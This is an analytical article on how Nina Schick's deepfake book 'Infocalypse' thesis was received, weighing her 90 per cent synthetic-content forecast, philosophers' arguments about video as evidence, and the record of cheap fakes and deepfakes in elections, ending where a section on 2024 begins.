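# Reception and criticism of Nina Schick's "Infocalypse" thesis on deepfakes

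## What the book claimed and how reviewers received it

Nina Schick is a political commentator and adviser who writes about how technology affects politics. Before her first book, she worked on the European Union's response to Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine and on Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. She had also worked for Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, on protecting elections from foreign interference.

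Schick's book appeared in Britain on 6 August 2020 as *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* and in the United States on 25 August as *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. It is a short book for general readers about deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, recordings and pictures made with artificial intelligence (AI). Schick argued that deepfakes would worsen an already bad information environment, which she called the Infocalypse. Press reviews were favourable but brief. The book's most lasting legacy is the statistic that 90 per cent of online content may be synthetic by 2026. The European police agency Europol credited it to Schick in 2022, and it was still circulating in autumn 2026.

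### Terms

Schick opens with a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The director Jordan Peele and the media company BuzzFeed made it in 2018 to warn viewers what AI could do. "Synthetic media" is the neutral term for images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, whatever the purpose. A deepfake, in the ordinary sense, is synthetic media that misrepresents a person or event. The word combines "fake" with "deep learning", the kind of machine learning used to make deepfakes.

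Disinformation is false content that people spread to deceive others, and misinformation is false content that they spread without intending to deceive.

Schick's definition of a deepfake varies. The Kirkus review of *Deepfakes* quotes an English sentence defining a deepfake as synthetic media used as disinformation or misinformation. The German edition of 2021 includes any artificially generated media, though Schick adds that this is only her own definition, in a field too new to have a consensus. Peele's Obama video is a deepfake under the wider definition but hardly one under the narrower, since it was a warning and revealed that it was fake. The choice of definition matters because it determines whether the billions of harmless AI videos that people now make each year are part of the problem.

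A cheap fake is a genuine recording that somebody has cut, slowed down, relabelled or shown out of context, which needs no AI. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* gives the example of viral clips of the politician Nancy Pelosi and the reporter Jim Acosta, whose makers had only changed the speed. Schick treats cheap fakes as the forerunners of deepfakes.

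The word "Infocalypse" is older than the book. Internet users had long joked about the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", meaning drug dealers, money launderers, paedophiles and terrorists. According to the technology site Beebom, the American technologist Aviv Ovadya brought the word into the mainstream. Transcend's *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (2018), a reprint of a BuzzFeed article, reports that he gave a talk titled "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area a few weeks before the 2016 presidential election. He argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter rewarded misleading and polarising material because they put clicks, shares and advertising money ahead of the quality of information, and he feared that the build-up was heading for a critical threshold. Hardly anyone took notice. Writing later in Noema, he described the danger as "a catastrophic failure of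 the marketplace of ideas" and asked whether civilisation would be hurt more by people believing nothing or by people believing lies.

Schick took over Ovadya's word "Infocalypse" and the question of how much bad information a society can absorb before it stops working. She also kept Ovadya's point that the Infocalypse develops over time rather than arriving on a single day. Ovadya had used the word for several ideas, but Schick used it only for the increasingly dangerous and untrustworthy information environment in which most people now live.

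Ovadya blamed the way platforms make money, but this plays a much smaller part in Schick's introduction. She emphasizes the speed of change, noting that four centuries separated the printing press from photography, while the internet, smartphones and social media arrived within three decades. She also emphasizes the people who exploit that change, from governments to lone influencers. Her version is harder to test. Researchers could in principle look for the effects of an advertising incentive in a platform's data, but her phrase "increasingly dangerous and untrustworthy" sets no threshold, and almost any bad news about information will fit it.

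### Five claims

The thesis is easier to judge in pieces. Schick does not number her claims, but five of them are definite enough to test.

1. The information environment is already corrupt. False material circulates on an unprecedented scale, people struggle to agree on basic facts, and cheap fakes are a foretaste of what AI will do better.
2. Film-quality fakery will soon be open to everyone. Within a few years any smartphone owner will be able to produce Hollywood-grade effects at almost no cost and with little skill.
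3. Fakes will disrupt elections. Deepfakes will turn up in them sooner or later, the American vote of November 2020 will show the rest of the world what to expect, and corrupted information will matter more in that vote than it did in 2016.
4. Anyone will be able to deny anything. Once AI can fake a recording, a person caught on a genuine one can call it fake.
5. Private people will suffer, through sexual imagery made without their consent, through fraud and through intimidation.

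Most of Schick's introduction is about claim 1, which does not depend on deepfakes. It includes three examples that did not require AI. The first is a broadcast argument she had in 2014 with a Kremlin-friendly commentator, a former adviser to Boris Yeltsin, who denied that Russia was at war in Ukraine. She writes that without a shared set of facts, the two had nothing to debate. The second is Moscow's denials after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The third is the case of "Lisa", a 13-year-old German girl. Russian state television falsely reported that refugees had raped her, and the story spread on social media until crowds protested outside the chancellery in Berlin.

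These cases show that governments lie and that the lies spread, but they show less about how much the lies changed. Schick thinks that public worry about immigration decided the Brexit referendum, and that Russia had stoked the migration crisis behind it, but her evidence for the link is the judgement of somebody who worked in the campaigns. That judgement may be right, but it doesn't measure the effect, and the introduction offers little to persuade a reader who doubts that disinformation changes many votes.

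Claim 1 stands on its own, so a shortage of deepfakes cannot refute it. Schick made this point herself in *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Asked in effect why the political disasters had not happened, she replied that older forms of disinformation were "already devastatingly effective", so nobody in politics had needed a deepfake yet. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the whole thesis hard to refute, because political deepfakes would prove her right if they arrived, and their absence could be explained by an environment already so corrupt that liars didn't need them.

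The smartphone forecast is more specific, though Schick later extended its timeline. In the book she allowed only a few years. In April 2021 she told the podcast that a YouTuber would match a Hollywood studio "by the end of the decade". She also said that a sophisticated video deepfake was still much harder to make than people supposed, and that some of the press coverage had been hysterical. These remarks are calmer than Hachette UK's blurb for *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse*, which promises technology that can "swing Presidential elections".

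Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, quotes two sentences about elections from the English edition of Schick's book. On page 21, Schick calls the coming American vote a "bellwether" for Western democracies and the rest of the world. On page 113, she expects the "corrupt information ecosystem" to play a greater role in 2020 than it had in 2016. Meneses treats both as warnings about deepfakes, but neither sentence mentions them. His finding that malicious deepfakes were almost absent from that election therefore does not refute her page 113 forecast. Only a fall in the influence of false information of every kind would refute it.

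The introduction covers denial only briefly, but the podcast discusses it more. Its example is the *Access Hollywood* tape of 2016, which caught Trump boasting about women. If the tape had surfaced in 2020, according to the podcast, he could have called it fake without sounding ridiculous. Researchers now call this advantage the liar's dividend. It differs from the other four claims because it requires only that the public know convincing fakes are possible.

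Schick acknowledges that she came to deepfakes from politics, but she insists that they also harm people's intimate lives. The Daily Beast's *How you can end up in a porn without even knowing it*, which carried a link to buy the book, presents sexual deepfakes as the starting point of a broader threat to civil liberties. The first deepfakes were indeed pornographic. An anonymous Reddit user posted them in late 2017, and the book's opening chapter is named after his forum.

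### Reviews, endorsements and readers

Independent press reviews are few, and critical ones are even harder to find. Kirkus, an American trade magazine that booksellers and librarians read for reviews of forthcoming books, gave the book a few hundred words, nearly all of them summary. Only the closing sentence gives a verdict, commending a "well-mounted argument" to readers interested in the criminal side of technology, although the book is mostly about politics. The review also reverses Schick's thesis by describing the Infocalypse as the result of accumulating deepfakes, whereas Schick argues that it came first and that deepfakes are its newest ingredient. Anyone who knew the book only through that review would have thought claim 1 depended entirely on the technology.

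The British commentary site Reaction published a longer and warmer review in August 2020, in the week of the Beirut port explosion, when fake videos of missiles were already circulating. Its reviewer understood the order of events better. The reviewer found the chapter on Western societies tearing themselves apart the most striking, and highlighted Schick's suggestion that America might be nearing a "tipping point" beyond which its democracy could no longer cope, the same threshold Ovadya described. The reviewer also predicted that Trump would cast doubt on postal voting by sharing a clip of a stolen ballot box, probably a cheap fake.

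The reviewer's argument then becomes weaker. The reviewer calls the coming AI problems "an order of magnitude more dangerous" and supports this by inviting readers to imagine a scandalous deepfake in the last days of a campaign, but does not ask why such a fake would do more harm than the ballot-box clip. The reviewer ends by praising Schick's remedies, which include learning how disinformation works, fact-checking, regulation, and joint investigations like the one in which CNN, Facebook, Twitter and the research firm Graphika exposed a Russian-backed operation in Ghana. The reviewer considers the book "thoroughly depressing" and important.

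Both reviewers wrote before the November election, so neither could check the most datable claim. Neither raised an objection either.

The best-known line about the book is Nick Cohen's, that it "hits you like a punch in the stomach". Hachette UK credits it to *The Observer*, and Hachette Book Group, the American publisher, uses it too. Both print it without a headline or a date, and no full review by Cohen seems to be in circulation. It is best read as an endorsement, like the lines beside it from Adam Boulton of Sky News, Jim Pickard of the *Financial Times* and Greg Williams of *Wired UK*. Publishers choose such lines because they are favourable. They show that well-placed British journalists were willing to put their names to the book, and nothing about whether its forecasts were sound. (The Kirkus verdict sits in the same lists, where it looks like one more blurb.)

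Readers on Goodreads were less polite, giving *Deepfakes* an average of about 3.7 out of 5 across 726 ratings. About 59 per cent of the ratings are four or five stars, and about 10 per cent are one or two. The reviews are anecdotal evidence from people who chose to write, several of whom had free advance copies. Still, the same complaints recur, including from readers who liked the book.

Readers and reviewers most often complain that the book is rushed, and one who wrote in Icelandic reports that Schick admits this in her afterword. The next most common complaint is that a book called *Deepfakes* has little about deepfakes. One reader in January 2021 found hardly more about them than in a Wikipedia entry. The table of contents partly supports this, since only two of the seven chapter titles mention deepfakes, while others cover Russia, the West, the rest of the world and Covid-19. Claim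 1 does require this wider scope, but a publisher who puts deepfakes on the cover of a book about disinformation will disappoint readers who wanted to learn about the technology.

The sharpest complaint is about Schick's terms. A reader in September 2021 objected to "lumping several distinct problems into a vague catchphrase" and recommended the philosophers Regina Rini and Don Fallis instead. Another protested that Schick had stretched "deepfake" to cover almost anything misleading. Her shifting definition supports the first complaint better than the second, since even at its broadest it covers only media made or altered with AI. A foreign ministry's lie about an airliner and a forged sexual video of a private citizen have different makers, victims and remedies, and using one name for what they have in common does little to help with either.

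The January 2021 reader also predicted that the book would "age badly". In December 2025, another reader wrote that the book's predictions had once sounded alarmist but had come true.

### The 90 per cent forecast

One prediction has circulated independently of the book. In *Facing reality?*, which eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology* dates to 28 April 2022, Europol's Innovation Lab wrote that experts estimated as much as 90 per cent of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The only source in the sentence's footnote is Schick's book, cited without a page number. The "experts" were therefore either Schick herself, a political adviser writing a popular book, or people she had talked to.

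Schick's later statements do not match Europol's sentence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she attributed the figure to "some experts", called it "a really punchy stat", and applied it to audiovisual content by the end of the decade. In Reaction's *Seeing is no longer believing*, she again cited unnamed experts and the end of the decade, but applied the figure only to video. A speakers' agency biography, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, gives the book's prediction as more than 90 per cent of all online content by 2030.

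The experts may have included Riparbelli, the chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-made corporate videos. Schick brought up the figure on the podcast just after praising Synthesia. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting "five years ago" that 95 per cent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. The timing also fits, and he had an obvious commercial interest in the forecast. But he does not mention Schick, and his percentage, date and subject all differ from hers.

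| Where the forecast appears | What it covers | Share | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riparbelli, recalling his own forecast of about 2020 | Internet content | 95% | 2025 |
| Schick to Wiblin and Harris, 2021 | Audiovisual content online | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| Schick to Reaction | Video | 90% | End of the decade |
| Europol, 2022 | Online content | As much as 90% | 2026 |
| Riva Media's biography of Schick | Online content | Over 90% | 2030 |

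Either the book put the claim differently from Schick's later remarks, or Europol's staff broadened the claim's subject and gave it an earlier date. Europol had written "may be", but press coverage dropped the uncertainty, as in Harrison's report, *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*. In April 2024, the trend analyst Klein (2024) answered a reader who had questioned the figure in his newsletter. In *Sourcing Truth*, he traced it through the website Futurism to Europol, which he considered "not a shabby source", but he did not follow Europol's footnote to Schick. In September 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) was still discussing the "90 percent Europol figure" alongside newer counts.

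Europol's next two sentences, which got less attention, define synthetic media as anything AI has generated or manipulated and add that most of it is made for gaming or to improve services or quality of life. So even a correct forecast would not have meant that nine-tenths of the internet was deceptive.

The 90 per cent forecast was wrong, at least for text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software that detects AI writing misses some AI text and flags some human text, so they corrected for its error rates, which they estimated partly by running it on pages from before 2022, when almost no AI text existed. In August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, far below the forecast even though counting edited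 pages works in its favour. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 per cent on the most central ones.

The figure is higher for new material. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and May 2025. AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed roughly level. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if its detector judged half or less of it to be human-written. Some paywalled publishers block Common Crawl, so the true human share may be larger. People also see less AI writing than its volume suggests, since 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google Search were human-written.

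Schick was talking about video rather than text in 2021, however, and the figures for video are higher and rougher. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found synthetic imagery in about a quarter of the top 30 TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, and in about 5 per cent of those on Instagram. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up providers' published counts to about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from a single service, Grok Imagine. There is no total for all video to compare this with, so the AI share can't be calculated.

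The nearest thing to a test of the video forecast comes from Kapwing, which makes video-editing tools. Its staff opened a new TikTok account and classed 59 per cent of the first 500 videos on the feed as "AI slop", against 21 per cent in the same exercise on YouTube Shorts, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* dates the TikTok sample to May 2026 and calls the method transparent but subjective. A new account's feed is also a poor guide to what established users see, let alone to all online video. Europol's version of the forecast has failed, with a few weeks of 2026 left. The version Schick gave on the podcast runs to the end of the decade and no longer sounds absurd, at least for TikTok.

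## Whether deepfakes are a new kind of threat to knowledge

Philosophers quote Schick more often than they argue with her. In *Deepfakes: A Survey and Introduction to the Topical Collection* (2024), which introduces twelve papers in the journal *Synthese*, Dan Cavedon-Taylor refers to her "often-quoted words" and says she warns that deepfakes may propel us toward an "information apocalypse". Like the Kirkus reviewer, he gets the order wrong, since Schick thinks the Infocalypse is already here.

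In one of the twelve papers, *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote does argue with Schick. He cites her as an example of what he calls the Epistemic Apocalypse narrative ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). People who accept this narrative believe that deepfakes will severely damage the way societies share knowledge, that deepfakes have no historical precedent, and that the solution is technological.

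The case for alarm is easiest to assess in the work of two other philosophers, Regina Rini and Don Fallis, who both published in August 2020, the month Schick's book came out.

### Rini's backstop

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from testimony, which means learning something because somebody tells you. She thinks people can usually rely on testimony, partly because a speaker who keeps getting things wrong becomes known as a liar or an idiot. Recordings increase that risk. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape from his own office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini calls this "acute correction". She puts more weight on "passive regulation", in which people who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it truthfully,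 even if no footage ever surfaces.

1. A viewer can learn from a recording without trusting the person who made it, much as she could by being there.
2. This independence lets recordings keep testimony honest, by exposing false reports and discouraging new ones.
3. Once people know that convincing deepfakes are easy to make, they can accept a recording only if they trust its source.
4. A recording that depends on trust is just more testimony, so it cannot settle disputes between witnesses.
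5. The check on testimony therefore fails, and speakers lose a reason to be truthful and careful.

Rini starts with the example of a painting in Berlin of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had visited the temple, and the view in the painting seemed wrong to her. A photograph confirmed that the painter had rearranged the scene to improve the composition. She worries that video will become like that painting, only as trustworthy as its maker's reputation.

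This can happen even if nobody falls for a fake. Rini expects the damage to come from "backstop crises", public disputes over whether a recording is genuine. She imagines a tape of Donald Trump colluding with Russian agents, which he dismisses as a deepfake, and admits that she would have serious doubts about the tape herself. She limits the argument to public events and calls her predictions "speculative and somewhat vague".

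Rini gives four reasons why video is different in response to the objection that testimony has survived decades of cheap photo editing. First, moving images grip people more than stills do. Second, fakers will be able to produce footage to order. In 2016 the Trump campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and pointed out that no camera had caught him. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked both overnight. Third, liars will be able to flood the public with conflicting videos until people stop trying to sort them out. Fourth, people who doubt a photograph can ask to see video, but they have nothing further to ask for if they doubt the video. This last reason is the best because it explains why Photoshop did so little harm without implying that deepfakes will be equally harmless.

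### Fallis's weaker claim

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020), which appeared online the day Schick's book came out in Britain, relies on a weaker assumption than Rini's argument. Fallis argues that deepfakes threaten knowledge by reducing the information recordings carry, even if recordings remain the same kind of evidence. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition, on which a signal carries the information that something happened if the signal is more likely when the thing happened than when it did not. The greater the difference in likelihood, the more information the signal carries. As Cavedon-Taylor explains, Fallis compares videos to the coral snake, whose coloured bands warn that it is venomous. As harmless snakes with the same bands become more common, the bands carry less information about whether a snake is venomous.

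Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a video turns up in 90 per cent of the cases where an alleged event happened. Where it did not happen, a false video turns up in 1 per cent of cases before deepfakes and in 10 per cent afterwards. If *p* is how likely the event seemed beforehand and *f* is the rate of false videos, Bayes' rule gives the confidence a viewer should have after seeing the video:

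0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| How likely the event seemed beforehand | Confidence when *f* is 1% | Confidence when *f* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 83% | 32% |

Deepfakes only slightly weaken video as evidence for an event that already seemed as likely as not. For a surprising event, such as a seemingly honest minister taking a bribe, they turn the video from strong evidence into something the viewer should probably disbelieve. Habgood-Coote answers that a change of degree does not support the idea that people are losing touch with a common reality. But the change can be large for surprising events, which are the ones people most want to see on video.

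Fallis had gone further a year earlier, saying in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that once deepfakes are cheap and easy, videos will be "no more probative, than a drawing". With the invented numbers, video would become worthless as evidence only if false videos turned up as often as true ones, 90 per cent of the time.

### Habgood-Coote's replies

Habgood-Coote denies that recordings ever gave knowledge without reliance on other people. He cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital photographs had long been easy to alter and that no catastrophe had followed. Lopes explained this by saying that where photographs serve as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished". Habgood-Coote also borrows a comparison with instruments from Sanford Goldberg. Someone who reads a thermometer trusts no particular person, but still depends on the people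 who design, operate and maintain thermometers to do their jobs properly. Viewers of a recording likewise depend on the people who film, edit and publish it. Some of those people were breaking the rules before deepfakes, with misleading cuts and false captions, so on this view deepfakes make an imperfect practice worse without changing the kind of knowledge it gives.

The Nixon tape fits this account rather well. It was damning partly because it came from Nixon's own recording system and he had handed it over himself. The same voice on a cassette from an anonymous sender would have harmed him less, even in 1974. In a footnote, Habgood-Coote also questions whether a check on testimony has to be independent of testimony, since different witnesses can check one another. Rini asserts this independence more than she argues for it.

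He then gives historical examples of faked photographs. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", which convinced much of the American public. After Mumler's trial in 1869 the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert made a series on the crimes of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had briefly held the city. He photographed the streets and actors posing as killers and victims, then put the heads of real Communards on the actors' bodies and painted over the joins. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with "composographs", collages of staged scenes and real faces, many of them sexualised pictures of women. Habgood-Coote regards them as forerunners of deepfake pornography.

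These cases prove that faking was common, but they are weaker evidence that it did little harm. In *Synthese* he says it is unclear whether people took Appert's pictures for genuine, but in a 2023 Cardiff University blog post, *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, he writes that the pictures seem to have convinced a large portion of the French public.

His better evidence comes from newspapers. American illustrated papers of the 1880s and 1890s altered photographs so freely that one editor wrote in 1898 that "everybody fakes". The blog post calls this period perhaps the best historical model for a world full of deepfakes. Yet readers did not give up on news photographs. According to the historian Andie Tucher, on whom Habgood-Coote relies, news photographers argued about faking, turned "fake" from the name of a technique into an insult, and built a professional identity around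 not doing it. That took decades, and the *Graphic* was still printing composographs in the 1930s. This history is therefore compatible with Rini's worry about the transition, because people may well adapt to deepfakes but could have a bad few decades first.

He also complains that the search for detection software distracts people from social causes, such as justified distrust of the media and the money made from sexual deepfakes. He would rather remove the profit from deepfake pornography, ban the forums, take down the open-source tools and make "deepfake" a term of abuse, as "fake" became for photographers.

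### His case against Schick

Habgood-Coote objects to Schick's definition of deepfakes, her historical account and her remedies. He reads pages 8 and 9 of her book as reserving "deepfake" for synthetic media intended to deceive, and points out that she has already called Jordan Peele's Obama video a deepfake on page 7. Her usage is inconsistent, but his paraphrase is slightly too narrow, because her stricter definition also covers misinformation. It would therefore include a copy of the video that was missing its ending and fooled someone, but not the video as Peele released it.

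His own definition is too broad. It covers any recording made with the help of deep learning, including, as he admits, a photograph from a camera that uses deep learning to focus. The ordinary sense of "deepfake" works better because it includes Peele's video and excludes such photographs.

The charge that Schick thinks deepfakes are unprecedented rests on pages 25 and 26, where she writes that manipulating media was until recently "the domain of specialists or those with immense resources". She thereby acknowledges that manipulation is old. Mumler, Appert and the staff of the *Graphic* were all specialists, so Habgood-Coote's examples are consistent with her claim. Schick gave Wiblin and Harris an example of her own. After Abraham Lincoln's assassination, a portrait maker who wanted a heroic picture put Lincoln's head on the body of John C. Calhoun, a defender of slavery, and by her account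 nobody noticed for about a century. She argues that fakes are now more accessible, more numerous and more realistic, and that people can fake more kinds of media. The history of photography doesn't refute her claim about access, though it does count against anyone who imagines that the public used to see only genuine pictures.

Habgood-Coote cites pages 195 to 198 of Schick's book as an example of looking to technology for the cure. Three pages later in his article, he lists the recommendations in her final chapter: raising awareness, supporting credible journalism and fact-checkers, developing tools to detect fakes and authenticate reliable material, and building institutions to counter political misinformation. Only the detection and authentication tools are technical. In the same passage, he objects that she wants to shore up established news organisations without asking what is wrong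 with them. This criticism is fair, but it is about her politics, and it undercuts the idea that she is fixated on technology.

### What easy fakes change

One part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. In 2023 he wrote that a convincing deepfake needed large sets of images, knowledge of the software's quirks, a lot of computing power and, for the best results, a skilled impersonator. He pointed to a 2022 fake of Volodymyr Zelensky in which the president's head sits off-centre on his neck. But Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes, writes in a 2026 University at Buffalo article that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, and that consumer tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 have pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero".

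People are also bad at spotting AI-generated video. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. Participants judged 60 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised as fake 79 per cent of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description.

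Viewers accepted 64 per cent of the real clips as real, and 57 per cent of the Veo 3 clips. In Fallis's terms, if the two kinds were equally common, a viewer's judgement that a clip was real would raise the probability that it was real from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. The test used only six Veo 3 clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, but a propagandist would also do that.

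Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias towards assuming clips are artificial, but on average their participants answered "real" slightly more than half the time. The bias appears mainly with natural scenery, where participants mistook about half of the real clips for AI-generated ones.

Schick's forecast of easy production has therefore come true for short clips, about five years after the book and well before the end of the decade, the date she gave on the podcast. A test of silent clips of about ten seconds cannot show whether a phone owner can match a Hollywood film.

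The central claim of the norms argument still holds after this change. If viewers can't tell from the picture whether a video is real, they have to go by who published it, which is what Habgood-Coote said they had been doing all along. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris concludes in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that footage from a reputable news organisation is still powerful evidence, while a realistic clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence. This fits the invented numbers, in which viewers of a broadcaster that keeps its own rate of false videos at 1 per cent are 83 per cent confident of the surprising event, even if the rate elsewhere has risen to 10 per cent. Harris concedes that people often trust the wrong sources, and that some refused to believe in the Moon landing even when good sources reported it.

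The arguments for not worrying about deepfakes have weakened. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis that the threat may be negligible even if false videos increase, because several things keep recordings reliable. By Cavedon-Taylor's account, these include the cost of making fakes, the punishment of harmful ones and a common interest in informative pictures. The cost has now fallen steeply. Punishment worked on newspaper photographers because they could lose their reputations and jobs, which an anonymous uploader does not risk. Habgood-Coote's suggestion that societies might let the know-how behind deepfakes die out also looks hopeless now that making one takes only a typed description.

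Atencia-Linares and Artiga also expect that if fakes became too common, people would start to ignore them and they would stop working. Cavedon-Taylor doubts this, noting that internet trolling became normal but is still harmful. The snake comparison also fails here, because a harmless snake needs predators to keep treating its coloured bands as a warning, while a propagandist who wants the public to trust nothing benefits when people stop trusting the signal.

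Habgood-Coote is right that deepfakes make a difference of degree when video comes from a known and careful source, but Rini is closer to the truth about video from strangers. She notes that smartphone footage of police brutality against Black people in the United States has let members of marginalised groups confront a public that did not believe them. Those witnesses had no news organisation to vouch for them, and their footage was persuasive because viewers did not have to take their word for it. Convincing fakes that are easy to make do the most damage to this kind of evidence.

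## Cheap fakes and the evidence from elections

Other sceptics worry more about the fakes people actually use, most of which need no AI, than about what a perfect fake would do to knowledge. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), a report for the American research institute Data & Society, introduced the term "cheap fake" eleven months before Schick's book came out.

### The cheap end of the scale

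Paris and Donovan place fakes on a spectrum. At one end are deepfakes, which they define more narrowly than usual as videos in which machine learning has blended or generated human faces and bodies. Further along are Photoshop edits, lookalikes, and footage that somebody has sped up, slowed down or put in a false context. Fakes further along the spectrum take less skill, so more people can make them. The crudest fakes can also be the hardest to detect, because forensic software looks for altered pixels and a relabelled video has none. They cite a video that people in rural India passed off as evidence of child kidnapping, which led to violence.

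The best-known American example is a slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi from May 2019, when she was Speaker of the House of Representatives. The slowing made her seem to slur her words at a conference, and the clip had millions of views within two days. The Associated Press (2019) compared it with the original C-SPAN footage and confirmed that it had been altered. Euronews (2019) reported that Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani tweeted a Pelosi video, deleted it, and then defended it as a "caricature" of the way she already spoke. Guests on *Fox & Friends* kept suggesting that she slurred.

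Paris and Donovan argue that power matters more than technique. "New media technologies do not inherently change how evidence works in society," they write. Somebody has to interpret a recording before others accept it as evidence, and they think the powerful have long used control over such decisions to protect their position. They fear that alarm about deepfakes will give a few experts even more of this control, at the expense of women, people of colour and LGBTQ people. The Pelosi video supports them in one respect, since Pelosi was among the most powerful politicians in the country and C-SPAN's recording could clear her, while a private citizen would have had neither advantage.

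*Deepfakes and cheap fakes* describes the deepfake process as the "least publicly accessible means of creating deceptive media", which stopped being true once people could make deepfakes by typing a description. The claim that cheap fakes already do the damage also needs qualifying. The Indian case involved violence, but the Pelosi reports show only that many people watched the video and that it changed what conservative commentators talked about. Nobody measured its effect on votes. Sceptics often ask for proof that deepfakes have changed an election, but that proof is missing for cheap fakes too.

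### The missing deepfakes of 2020

Schick expected the American election of 2020 to show the world what was coming. Meneses lists her among about a dozen politicians, academics and technologists who gave warnings before the election, but finds almost nothing of what they had warned about. The most discussed case was a faked video of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which Trump tweeted. A more serious one was a 64-page dossier on Hunter Biden's supposed business in China. Its author, "Martin Aspen", did not exist, and AI had generated his photograph, but the lies in the dossier were ordinary text.

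Meneses gives four reasons for the absence of malicious deepfakes. Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against them early in 2020. California and Texas passed laws, and California's banned deceptive recordings of candidates within 60 days of an election. Good deepfakes were still expensive to make, and the public had become more aware of disinformation. He concedes that the warnings look exaggerated, but argues that "it was this exaggeration that enabled the creation of a climate" in which deepfakes could do little.

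As it stands, this defence is very hard to refute, because it takes the absence of a flood of deepfakes as evidence that the warnings worked, when a flood would also have vindicated them. Meneses suggests that platforms may have blocked deepfakes that the public never heard about. But parts of his account can be checked. He reports that the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes it was tested on. If forgers had uploaded large numbers of deepfakes, and the platforms' filters were about as good as that program, many would have got through and somebody would probably have noticed.

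He also gives a simpler explanation, much like Schick's on the 80,000 Hours podcast, that older tricks already worked, while a deepfake cost more and was more likely to attract attention. That would have been true even without any warnings. A year before the vote, the security firm Nisos had predicted on similar grounds that deepfakes would not be widespread.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from later elections, because researchers and reporters have spoken to people who make fakes. An Indian AI artist who works as Sahid SK told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024), that he made memes rather than realistic fakes because "everybody's afraid of legal notices". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly reports that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational risk. So Meneses was probably right that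 fear of consequences restrains some people, but he has no evidence that the warnings of 2019 and 2020 created that fear.

Schick partly changed her position within weeks of the election. In *Don't Underestimate the Cheapfake*, which MIT Technology Review published in December 2020, she accepted that deepfakes had not disrupted the election and that the fears had been exaggerated. Her main example of a cheapfake was an image that Lijian Zhao, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had tweeted on 30 November. It showed a grinning Australian soldier holding a bloody knife to an Afghan child's throat. Schick thought a Photoshop novice could have made it, yet Australia's prime minister demanded an apology, which China refused to give.

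The image caused a diplomatic row because of who had posted it and because an Australian inquiry had just found credible evidence that soldiers had murdered Afghan civilians and prisoners. Its realism mattered little. That explanation is close to Paris and Donovan's view, and it changes the role of cheap fakes in Schick's thesis. In the book she treated them as forerunners of something worse, but in the article she described them as already having political effects. She advised readers to deal with the visual disinformation they already had instead of asking when political deepfakes would arrive.

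Her other forecast for 2020, that corrupted information would matter more than in 2016, was more accurate. After the vote, Trump falsely claimed that Democrats had stolen the election. Millions of his supporters believed him without needing a deepfake to convince them, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of them stormed the Capitol.

### Counting fakes in 2024

The next big test of Schick's thesis came in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. By then image generators and voice-cloning services were cheap and popular, so cost was no longer much of a barrier to making deepfakes.

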